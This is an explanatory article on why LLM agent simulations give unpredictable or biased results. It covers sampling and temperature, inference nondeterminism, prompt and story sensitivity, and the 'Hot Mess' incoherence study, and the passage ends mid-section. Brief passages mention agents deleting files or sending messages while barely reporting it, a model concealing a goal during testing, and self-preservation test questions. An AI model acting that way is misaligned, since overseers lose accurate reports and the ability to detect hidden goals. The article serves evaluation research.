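# Bias and unpredictability in language-model agent simulations, and how to evaluate them

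## What does it mean for a language model to be biased or unpredictable in a simulation?

A language-model simulation is a computer experiment in which one or more large language models receive roles, a situation and a set of possible actions, while ordinary software carries their choices from one step to the next. Researchers have simulated two-player games, diplomatic crises, small towns and offices this way. Some use the models as inexpensive substitutes for people, while others want to know how the models themselves behave, ideally before anyone gives them real work. The same simulation can end differently when it is run again or when someone rewrites a role description, which makes it unpredictable. Its results can also lean consistently in a direction nobody intended, which is bias. The two problems have different remedies, and telling them apart starts with understanding how a model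 produces text, because chance enters at that step.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole passage is then a product:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

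The vertical bar means "given". The software generates text by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model for the next draw. Suppose a prompt ends with "I choose to", and the model gives "cooperate" a probability of 0.70, "defect" 0.25, and everything else 0.05 together. Over many runs of that exact prompt, about 70 in 100 continue with "cooperate", but you can't tell from the prompt which ones will. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At a low temperature the most likely token is drawn nearly every time, and at a high one the other tokens are drawn more often.

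Small chances add up over a long simulation. An agent that cooperates with probability 0.9 in each of ten rounds will cooperate in all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The probability would not stay at 0.9, though, because a defection in round three becomes part of the model's input in round four.

The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then post-train it to act as an assistant with particular manners and values. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes two of the main steps in post-training. Finetuning trains the model on example instructions and answers, and preference tuning pushes it towards answers that human raters or a stronger model prefer. So a model already has habits when it enters a simulated negotiation, whatever role the experimenter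 assigns it.

### How a scaffold turns text into action

A language model alone only produces text and keeps no record from one call to the next. The software around it provides memory and tools and sets the order of events. Van Duijn and colleagues call this software the harness and write "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". Many other researchers call it a scaffold. An agent, in this sense, is a language model with a goal or role that chooses actions over several steps, and the scaffold makes those steps possible.

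In each round of a two-player game, the scaffold builds a prompt from the role description, the rules and the moves so far, and sends it to the model. It then searches the reply for a legal move, calculates the payoffs, and adds the result to the history that both agents receive in the next round. The scaffold also needs a rule for replies that contain no legal move, such as asking again or filling in a default, and that rule is as much a part of the experiment as the payoffs are.

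A simulated town needs a much more elaborate scaffold, meaning the code around the model. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) filled a small video-game world called Smallville with 25 agents, all running on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each agent has a persona, the character description that goes into its prompt. John Lin's persona describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper "who loves to help people", names his wife and son, and lists which neighbours he knows and what he thinks of them. The scaffold splits this description at the semicolons and stores the pieces as John's first memories. It then adds everything he perceives to the same list, in plain sentences.

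The list soon grows too long for a prompt, so the scaffold has to select from it. It scores every memory on three things:

- Recency, which shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the scaffold last retrieved the memory.
- Importance, an integer from 1 to 10 that the language model supplies when the memory is created. Cleaning up a room got a 2, and asking out a crush got an 8.
- Relevance, the similarity between numerical representations of the memory and of the current situation.

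The scaffold rescales the three scores to between 0 and 1, adds them with equal weight, and puts as many of the top-ranked memories as will fit into the prompt. When the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day, it prompts the model to draw general conclusions from the latest records and stores those as memories. It also prompts the model for a plan of the day and breaks the plan into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, an agent named Klaus would eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00, because lunch is plausible at each of those times. For conversations, the scaffold prompts the two agents in turn, each time supplying what the speaker remembers about the other, until one of them ends the exchange.

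Park and colleagues chose 0.995 and 150, and other values would have put different sentences into the prompts, so none of these numbers is a property of the language model.

### Four kinds of simulation

The simplest kind is the repeated game, in which agents face the same small decision many times over. The standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same moment, without seeing each other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, use the usual payoffs over ten rounds. The first number in each cell goes to player 1:

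| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But over ten rounds, two players who always defect get 10 points each, while two who always cooperate get 30 each. Taking turns exploiting each other also earns less than steady cooperation, because a cooperator and a defector together earn 5 points a round and two cooperators earn 6. Repetition lets players reward and punish each other, because they can respond to what happened in earlier rounds. Ye and colleagues measure the average payoff and the share of moves that are cooperative.

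In a wargame, agents play states, leaders or advisers during a crisis. Each turn, an agent chooses from a list of actions that may range from sending diplomatic messages to launching a military strike, and the scaffold or another model determines the consequences. Researchers usually want to know how far the conflict escalates, and agents may choose the worst actions very rarely.

Simulated societies of language-model agents go back to Smallville. Social scientists had built artificial populations for decades, but they had to write every rule of behaviour by hand. In Smallville, the agents talk to one another. Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Within two game days, twelve other agents had heard about it, and five of them turned up. The number of agents who knew that one of them was running for mayor rose from one to eight. Later projects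 are far larger. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a simulated city with more than 10,000 agents and a simulated social network built for up to a million.

The Smallville numbers come from a single two-day simulation, which took several days of computing and cost thousands of dollars. One run is enough to show that such a party can happen, but not to estimate how often it would. Park and colleagues compared versions of the scaffold by interviewing agents who shared one simulated history, because rerunning the town for each version would have led to different states. They also wrote that the robustness of their agents was "still largely unknown".

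In the fourth kind, the staged workplace, an agent gets an assignment from an invented employer and might have an email account, a folder of documents and some software tools. The researcher plants something in the material, such as a conflict between the assignment and a rule, and records how the agent responds. Because the agent acts through tools, it may delete a file or send a message and barely mention it in its final report.

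### Standing in for people, or studying the model

Any of these set-ups can serve either of two purposes, and the purpose determines what counts as an error. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) discusses one of them, using agents as proxies for human individuals, which appeals to researchers where real experiments are "costly, slow, or ethically constrained". The model is then an instrument for studying people, and it is faulty if its post-training makes every simulated citizen agreeable.

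A researcher who studies the model itself would treat that same agreeableness as a finding. Van Duijn and colleagues place such work in a field called machine behaviour, in which researchers observe intelligent machines roughly as ethologists observe animals. One reason to observe them is that even an engineer who knew everything about a model's architecture and training data might be unable to predict its response in a new situation. In this kind of study, comparison with people is optional, and a departure from human behaviour does not invalidate the results.

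### Four quantities that the word "unpredictable" mixes up

We can write the outcome of a simulation as a function Y(c, s), where Y is whatever the researcher measures, such as the share of cooperative moves or whether a strike took place. The configuration, c, is everything the experimenter fixes beforehand, including the model version, prompts, personas, memory, rules, available actions and other agents. The random seed, s, is the number that starts a random number generator, but here it also represents all the chance in one complete play-through, or run. If a company's model does not let outsiders set the seed, s is simply a label for the run. The average of Y over many seeds, with the configuration held fixed, is μ(c).

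- Run-to-run variance is the variance of Y(c, s) over s, with c fixed. It measures how much the outcome moves when nothing changes except chance.
- Configuration sensitivity is μ(c′) − μ(c), where c′ differs from c in one part, such as the layout of a persona.
- Systematic bias is the average of μ(c) over a stated set of configurations, minus a stated reference value r.
- Tail risk is the probability that Y(c, s) lands in a rare and severe region, such as a nuclear launch.

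To estimate run-to-run variance, a researcher has to repeat the whole simulation. Ye and colleagues play each configuration 30 times with different seeds and treat the run, not the round, as the unit of analysis. Rounds within a game are not independent, because each round's prompt contains the earlier rounds. Variance between runs also differs from variety among the agents within a run, since a simulated town could have very different agents and still produce the same election result every time.

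Configuration sensitivity covers two kinds of change, which Ye and colleagues distinguish. Some changes alter the substance of the simulation, such as the network of acquaintances, and these may legitimately change the outcome. Others alter only the presentation, such as showing a persona as a table instead of a paragraph. Framing, the way a prompt describes a decision whose options and payoffs stay the same, is mostly of the second kind. If a conclusion about cooperation depends on the layout of a persona, it is hard to see it as a conclusion about cooperation. This concern motivates robustness audits, which are planned checks of whether a finding survives reasonable changes of configuration.

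Tail risk should be listed separately because it can matter a great deal even when averages and variances look harmless. An action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in each run will not appear in a set of 30 runs about 97% of the time.

### Why a bias needs a reference point

Bias is the only one of the four quantities defined by comparison with a value from outside the simulation, so its size depends on which value is chosen. Take a model that cooperates in 60% of its moves in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Compared with an even split between the two options, it is biased 10 percentage points towards cooperation. Compared with the game-theoretic prediction, it is biased 60 points, because players will never cooperate if they know which round is last, care only about their own points and expect the same of each other. They will defect in round ten because no later round can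 be affected, which leaves them no reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same reasoning applies back to round one. People do depart from the theory. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, the pair often cooperated. Compared with people who also cooperated 60% of the time, the model would show no bias in its average.

Even "the optimal strategy" is an incomplete reference unless it specifies the opponent. Against a player who always cooperates, the best strategy is to defect in all ten rounds, which earns 50 points. Against a player who cooperates first and then copies the other's previous move, constant defection earns only 14 points, while the best strategy, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, earns 32.

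When agents stand in for people, matching the human average is often not enough. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to compare the spread of behaviour too. In their example of a number-picking game, GPT-4 reproduced the human favourites, 33, 50 and 66, but picked less popular numbers much more rarely than people did. Wu and colleagues call this tendency an "average persona". A study that compared only averages could miss it.

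Bias can also be judged against a persona. In Smallville, other agents suggested that Isabella turn her party into a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event. These ideas didn't fit her character, but she rarely refused, and she later said she was interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, had made the agents too cooperative. They were claiming a bias relative to the written character, which could exist even if many real hosts are just as accommodating.

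### Two models with the same average

Two models can strike equally often on average but differ in when they strike. In a hypothetical wargame with ten equally common scenarios, two models each launch a strike in 10% of all games. Model A strikes in every run of one scenario, a border incident, and never in the other nine. Model B strikes at random in one out of ten runs of every scenario.

Code a strike as 1 and no strike as 0. The total variance is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for both models. But total variance is the sum of two parts, the average variance between runs of the same scenario and the variance between the scenarios' own averages, and the models divide it in opposite ways:

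| | Strike rate, border incident | Strike rate, other nine | Variance between runs of a scenario | Variance between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Model B | 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0 |

Anyone who knows the scenario can predict Model A perfectly, but knowing it doesn't help predict Model B, for which the best forecast is always a 10% chance of a strike. Model A therefore has extreme configuration sensitivity and no run-to-run variance, while Model B has run-to-run variance and no sensitivity to the scenario. Both have the same systematic bias over the ten scenarios if the reference is a player who never strikes.

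The difference also affects which tests would detect the strikes. A tester who picks one scenario at random and runs it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no strike from Model A, but only about a 3 in 100,000 chance (0.9¹⁰⁰) of seeing none from Model B. A tester who runs each of the ten scenarios once is certain to see Model A strike, and has a 35% chance of seeing no strike from Model B. Once Model A's operator has found the border incident, they can keep the model away from such situations or look for the detail in the story that triggers the strike. Model B could strike in any scenario, so its operator has to lower the rate itself or put a check between the model and the weapon.

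## How much does behaviour vary when the same simulation is run again?

An agent can produce different results when an experiment is repeated without any changes. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave an agent four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. They tried 432 configurations on each task, varying things like the information in the prompt, the time limit and the size of the model, and ran each configuration five times. In 42% of cases, the agent submitted an answer in some of the five runs but not in others. Among runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations accounted for 46.1% of the variance in scores. The other 53.9% came from differences between runs of the same configuration.

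### Temperature

Temperature is the one source of this variation that experimenters usually set themselves. If a model gives token i the probability pᵢ at temperature 1, then at temperature T the software draws that token with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For the earlier "I choose to" prompt, if we treat everything except "cooperate" and "defect" as a single token, the formula gives:

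| Temperature | Cooperate | Defect | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 54% | 32% | 14% |

As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces noise but also changes the average behaviour. At temperature 0, this agent would never defect on that prompt, even though the model assigns defection a probability of one in four.

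Changing the temperature can change results substantially. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested the coding model DeepSWE-preview, which solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. The standard deviation between repetitions was 1.0 percentage points at both settings, so the lower temperature reduced the success rate by about a third without making it more consistent. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at 0.2 and at 0.

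### Rounding errors at temperature zero

Some variation remains even at temperature 0 because computers round numbers. They store most of them with a limited count of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In the usual format, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to the much larger number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Language models add up very long lists of numbers for every token, so the order of the additions can affect their output.

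Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the order of the additions changes between runs because a server processes requests from many users together, in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. An agent's prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities at a busy moment than at a quiet one. A common earlier explanation, that graphics processors do many things at once and add up the results in whatever order they arrive, is mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gave exactly the same answer every time.

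*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these tiny differences change the output only where two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token, but a long text contains many such near-ties. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

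With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. That software took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test on a smaller model, and only people who control the server can use it. Fixing the random seed doesn't help because, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), it controls the randomness of sampling but doesn't remove numerical differences.

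The number format matters too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, in four small models, the probability of the top token varied roughly 4.5 to 11 times as much in BF16, a common format with fewer significant digits, as in FP16. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding also shifts the probabilities at higher temperatures, though I expect ordinary sampling to cause much more of the variation there.

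### How one early word changes the outcome

When two wordings of a birthplace are almost equally likely, either is harmless in an essay. But in an agent's run, a difference in wording can lead to a different action, which can produce a different result from the environment and change what the agent does next.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs a fault in a real open-source program and automatic tests check the repair. They ran each task ten times at each of two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. For DeepSWE-preview in one of the scaffolds, the median token at which two runs of the same task first differed was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0.

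In one pair of runs at temperature 0, a Qwen3 model had to add a method to part of the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the model searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, and its fix passed the tests.

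Final scores over the full 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten repetitions, with a median standard deviation of 1.5 points. Results on single tasks vary much more, because lucky and unlucky runs largely cancel in an average of 500. If chance acts independently on each task, a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the average corresponds to about 34 points on a typical single task (1.5 × √500). The single-task figure is more relevant to a simulated war, which is more like one task than an average of 500.

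Results also varied between repeated attempts at the same task. In the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so 37.4% of the tasks were solved in some attempts and not in others.

Agents can be just as erratic at office work. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Variance was highest on complicated tasks involving several applications, where agents have more chances to make an early mistake. Results were steadier in *ORAgentBench* (2026), which reports three runs of one agent on planning and optimisation problems. The largest standard deviation in any of its measures was 0.065. However, those measures are again averages over many tasks, and the agent mostly failed the hardest ones, which leaves less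 room for variation.

Repeated runs sometimes diverge at a predictable point. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) traced repeated runs of a company's document-search system and found that they mostly diverged when the model planned what to look up. Runs of a simulated town like Smallville might similarly diverge when agents make their morning plans, since those plans shape the whole day.

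Some variation between runs comes from the system around the model rather than from the model's choices. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors, timeouts, retry rules and outside services among the causes. If a scaffold records "defect" whenever a reply arrives too late, a slow connection will make the model look hostile.

### Updates to hosted models

In everything above, the model stayed the same. A researcher who uses a model through a company's online service can't be sure of that. The company may retrain the model, add hidden instructions or change a safety filter without announcing it or changing the product's name.

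A model update is technically a change of configuration, but the researcher sees only that today's runs differ from last month's and may attribute the difference to chance. If all the runs with one persona take place in March and all the runs with another in April, and the model is updated in between, any change in behaviour it causes will look like an effect of the persona. Alternating the two personas throughout would prevent this. Using a dated version of the model, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, would also prevent it, as long as the company keeps that version available and unchanged. A dated version doesn't remove the rounding differences, however.

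### The Hot Mess study

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether a model's mistakes come from a consistent tendency or an unlucky run. Their larger question was whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being "a hot mess" that pursues no goal in particular.

They split a model's error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

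Bias here is measured against the correct behaviour. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by error. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The two imaginary wargame models from the first section show how to calculate incoherence. Suppose that striking is always wrong, and code the outcomes as 1 and 0 as before. If a model strikes with probability q in some scenario, its error there is q, its squared bias is q² and its variance is q(1 − q). Its incoherence over several scenarios is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. Model A scores 0 because it never varies within a scenario. Model B, which strikes in one out of ten runs of every scenario, scores 0.9.

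Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of them models from 2025, on several kinds of task:

- GPQA and MMLU, which are multiple-choice tests of graduate-level science and general knowledge.
- SWE-Bench, where they recorded which automatic tests each repair passed.
- Safety questions about matters such as self-preservation, both as multiple choice and with free answers.
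- An artificial task, in which they trained small models of their own to imitate a simple mathematical procedure for finding the lowest point of a curved surface.

They normally took at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they took three samples with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance on these two tests includes some configuration sensitivity as well as run-to-run variance. For multiple-choice questions, they used a more elaborate version of the split, based on probabilities, but squared errors gave similar results.

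Hägele and colleagues' most consistent finding was that incoherence was higher on questions where a model typically used more reasoning tokens or took more actions. This was true in every setting. For Qwen3, the pattern was nearly identical at all model sizes, even though the larger models got more answers right. Bias can't be measured for free answers to the safety questions, because there is no correct answer, but these answers also varied more when the reasoning was longer. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer to one question about being disconnected in nearly every sample.

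Model size had a less consistent effect. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In the artificial task, incoherence clearly rose with size, because bias fell faster than variance as models grew.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged several o4-mini answers to the same GPQA question, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, as theory predicts, and bias stayed the same. An agent in the middle of a task often can't do this, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be repeated and averaged.

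### Objections to the study

One of RobertM's objections in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* is that a nearly perfect model can score as extremely incoherent. In a single scenario, incoherence is q(1 − q)/q, or 1 − q, where q is the share of runs in which the model errs. A model that launches a forbidden strike once in 1,000 runs therefore scores 0.999, while one that launches it every time scores 0, even though the first model is preferable.

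On their blog, Hägele and colleagues answer that they care about what errors look like, "rather than how frequently they occur". That is reasonable to measure, and errors that point in different directions are somewhat reassuring because they are less likely to add up to a plan. But nobody can judge how dangerous a model is from this measure without also knowing the error rate. The measure also describes only the behaviour that appeared in the test, so a model that concealed a goal during testing could look incoherent and harmless.

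Question difficulty is another problem, since models reason longer about harder questions. One reader of the critique thought this made the main result trivial, because harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are variance. I don't think that is quite right, because by the formula above, failing a given test more often lowers the incoherence on that test. The score rises on hard tasks only if the failures are spread over tests that the model sometimes passes.

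Hägele and colleagues also tried to hold difficulty constant by splitting all the samples for one question at the median length. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, with about the same accuracy. The question may still explain the difference, because a short argument might plausibly lead to only one or two of the four options, while a long one can end up at any of them, whichever model is reasoning. When they let models reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be more a sign that a run has gone wrong than a cause of it.

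The word "incoherence" was also a problem. One of the authors conceded this in a reply to the critique and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. A model could be consistent within each run but differ between runs, for instance by choosing a different plan each time and following it. The measure can't distinguish this from aimless behaviour.

It also combines failures that need different remedies. An agent might lose track of an instruction from thousands of tokens earlier, fail to look up a fact that would have stopped it, or have all the relevant information and weigh it badly. Repeating the instruction just before the decision should fix the first failure but do little for the other two.

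Another commenter raised the further difficulty that randomness is sometimes the best strategy in a simulation. A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move at random, with equal probability, can't be exploited, but a measure that treats variation between runs as error would penalise this strategy.

RobertM also argued that the results on model size were mixed and, on balance, counted against the paper's emphasis on growing incoherence. The authors' revised blog post calls the relationship "inconsistent", which seems fair. They still regard their results as some evidence that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than a model pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. I think that evidence is weak, because a wrong answer to a science question usually reflects a lack of ability and has little to do with goals. The finding about length is much better supported, and it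 matters more here because simulations are long.

### Comparing answers that have no correct version

Most simulations have no correct answers to check against, but researchers can still measure variance by comparing repeated runs. The comparison is easy when agents pick from a list of actions and harder when they write free text, because two answers can say the same thing in different words.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) made an early attempt to measure this variation in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They used BERTScore, which represents each token as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. It pairs each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities in both directions. "People like foreign cars" and "consumers prefer imported cars" get a high score,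 although they share only one word. The researchers subtracted the rescaled score from 1 to get an inconsistency score, which is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones.

To check the measure, they had GPT-4o mini answer questions from a standard test of truthfulness and then alter its own answers in specified ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, and rearranging sentences gave 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the wording as similar as possible gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or higher as a sign of some real difference in meaning.

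In the wargame, the model advised the US president during a crisis with China over Taiwan. Shrivastava and colleagues collected 20 answers to the same prompt at temperature 1.0, averaged the inconsistency over all 190 pairs, and repeated this 20 times for each of five models. All five models' answers differed far more than rewording could explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. One pair of GPT-4 answers had an inconsistency score of 0.73. In the first answer, GPT-4 withdrew a damaged destroyer for repairs and held back further troops. In the second, it spent $200 million on speeding up automated defences and authorised non-lethal force.

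Lower temperatures reduced the inconsistency, but even at a temperature of 0.2 the responses differed by more than rewording alone would explain. Inconsistency also fell when the prompt then described a specific incident, perhaps because the incident left fewer sensible responses. Every run in that second stage started from the same earlier answer, so the study doesn't show how far 20 separate crises would have diverged.

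These models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the method's weaknesses are more lasting. BERTScore averages over tokens, so a single decisive word has little effect on the score of a long answer, even when it changes "authorise the strike" to "delay the strike". The validation shows the same problem, since answers with a changed meaning scored only 0.37, well below the GPT-4 pair that differed in both wording and content. The score also doesn't measure severity. Two different lists of diplomatic meetings could score higher than a blockade and a negotiation described in similar terms, and a model that recommended an invasion in identical words every time would get a perfect 0.

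## How much do wording, role descriptions and story change what an agent does?

Simulation results vary partly by chance, but small edits to the prompt can also shift an agent's average behaviour. Researchers first measured this sensitivity on ordinary test questions, where a known right answer makes a shift easy to detect.

### Format, option order and paraphrase

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of the prompts for 53 classification tasks, such as the capitalization, the punctuation after a label like "Passage", or the numbering of the options. With the open model LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy could differ by as much as 76 percentage points between two layouts of the same task, though the median gap between the best and worst of ten layouts was 7.5 points. A layout that suited one model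 often didn't suit another, so the choice of layout could also change which model scored higher.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, repeated the exercise with newer models and more kinds of change. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in points, from the original prompt to the worst variant of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests:

| | Typos and spacing | Characters added around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrase |
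|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-32b | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing did little harm to most models, possibly because the language model that wrote the paraphrases also tidied up the questions. Even so, a single kind of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues also estimate that the changes account for up to half of the variance in a model's right and wrong answers, but they ran each variant only once, so that figure includes some run-to-run variance. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reports that frontier models were largely robust to 13 kinds of altered text on competition mathematics, although Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

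Some of this sensitivity comes from the software that reads the answers. It can look for the letter the model writes or compare the probabilities the model gives to the text of each option. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, tested 12 open models under 26 ordinary combinations of option order, prompt format and scoring method, all at temperature 0. One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31% to 89%. On average, models got 60% of the questions right in all of the option orders, 40% in all of the formats, and 31% with all of the scoring methods. Even when the scoring stayed the same, the format changed which model came first. When the options were labelled with plain letters, gemma4-31b came first in every option order, but qwen3-14b did when they were labelled with digits.

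Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that prompt sensitivity is largely a product of rigid scoring. On one science test, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy over 12 prompt templates was 28 points when software compared option probabilities, but only 0.5 points when a second language model judged the written answers. However, when people checked the answers to 300 questions from six tests, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. The rest switched between right and wrong, even though the averages barely moved.

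Simulations can have the scoring problem too, since a new layout may lead a model to phrase the same move in a way the scaffold doesn't recognise.

### Why the same meaning can produce a different answer

People usually understand a game the same way whether they see its payoffs in a table or in a paragraph. Nothing in a language model's basic training requires it to treat the two versions alike, and the wording is often useful evidence about the next token. In an economics textbook, a payoff table may well come before a passage that works out the selfish strategy. If the same payoffs appear in a story about two neighbours, the next paragraph could be very different.

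Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the cause inside the model. At each layer of its calculations, a model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, h. For two prompts with the same meaning and a possible next token y, the difference in log-probability is approximately limited by

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

where g measures how strongly the log-probability responds to small changes in h, and the last term is the distance between the two representations. A model that drew equivalent prompts together would keep this limit low. Liu and Chu found the opposite in Llama3.2-3B, where the distance grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. When they forced the two representations to be equal at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell.

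The result is suggestive, but the difference can be small even when the limit is high. The models were also small (at most 4 billion parameters), and larger ones may group equivalent prompts better.

### One investigation told as three stories

Changing the story around a set of rules is a bigger intervention than changing the layout. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) presents three text games with the same decision structure. The agent is a student tracing a disease outbreak on an island, a support engineer fixing an IT fault, or a detective solving a diamond theft in a mansion.

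In each game the agent works through four stages: it classifies the problem, identifies the culprit, traces the source or location, and chooses a remedy or determines the method. It can read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move between six locations. It can use each source only once per stage, and between stages the scaffold clears everything from its memory except the previous answer. Wang and colleagues gave the agents ten personas based on learning styles, such as "methodical" or "hands-on". Each persona had a description of about 80 words, which stayed the same in every game. Three models played seven scenarios of each game three times with each persona, making 1,890 sessions in total.

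GPT-4o divided its actions as follows, with the remainder spent on moving:

| | Read | Talk | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 24% | 29% | 6% |
| IT fault | 58% | 6% | 7% |
| Diamond theft | 39% | 18% | 19% |

The other two models, LLaMA-3.1-70B and GPT-OSS-120B, also read most in the IT game, talked most in the disease game and tested most in the mansion. Wang and colleagues call these tendencies narrative priors.

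To compare the influence of story and persona, they averaged the three trials of each combination and calculated, for each type of action,

η² = Σ n_g (ȳ_g − ȳ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the action's share in one observation, ȳ is the overall average, and ȳ_g is the average of the n_g observations in group g. η² is the proportion of the total variance that lies between the group averages. For reading, talking and testing, grouping the observations by story gave an η² 5 to 31 times as high as grouping them by persona. The one exception in the study was moving between locations, where persona explained slightly more of the variance than story for LLaMA (0.25 against 0.21).

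These ratios depend on which stories and personas the experiment used. The ten learning styles are fairly similar, and including a persona who never spoke to strangers would presumably have increased the share of variance explained by persona. Wang and colleagues partly tested this by telling GPT-4o agents to make at least 60% of their actions the same type. The instruction raised that type's share in eight of nine cases, but the share still differed between games by 17 to 27 percentage points.

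These habits don't depend on the verbs that name the actions in the menu. When Wang and colleagues replaced "read", "talk" and the other verbs with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA in 21 further sessions, talking in the disease game rose from 31% to 52%, and reading remained dominant in the IT game.

However, the games are not perfectly matched. The IT game has five characters to talk to and the others have seven, but that difference is too small to explain a fall in talking from 29% to 6%. Another explanation is harder to rule out: the documents in the IT game may contain better clues, which would make heavy reading a reasonable response to the game and not just to its story.

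### Which personas survive a change of story

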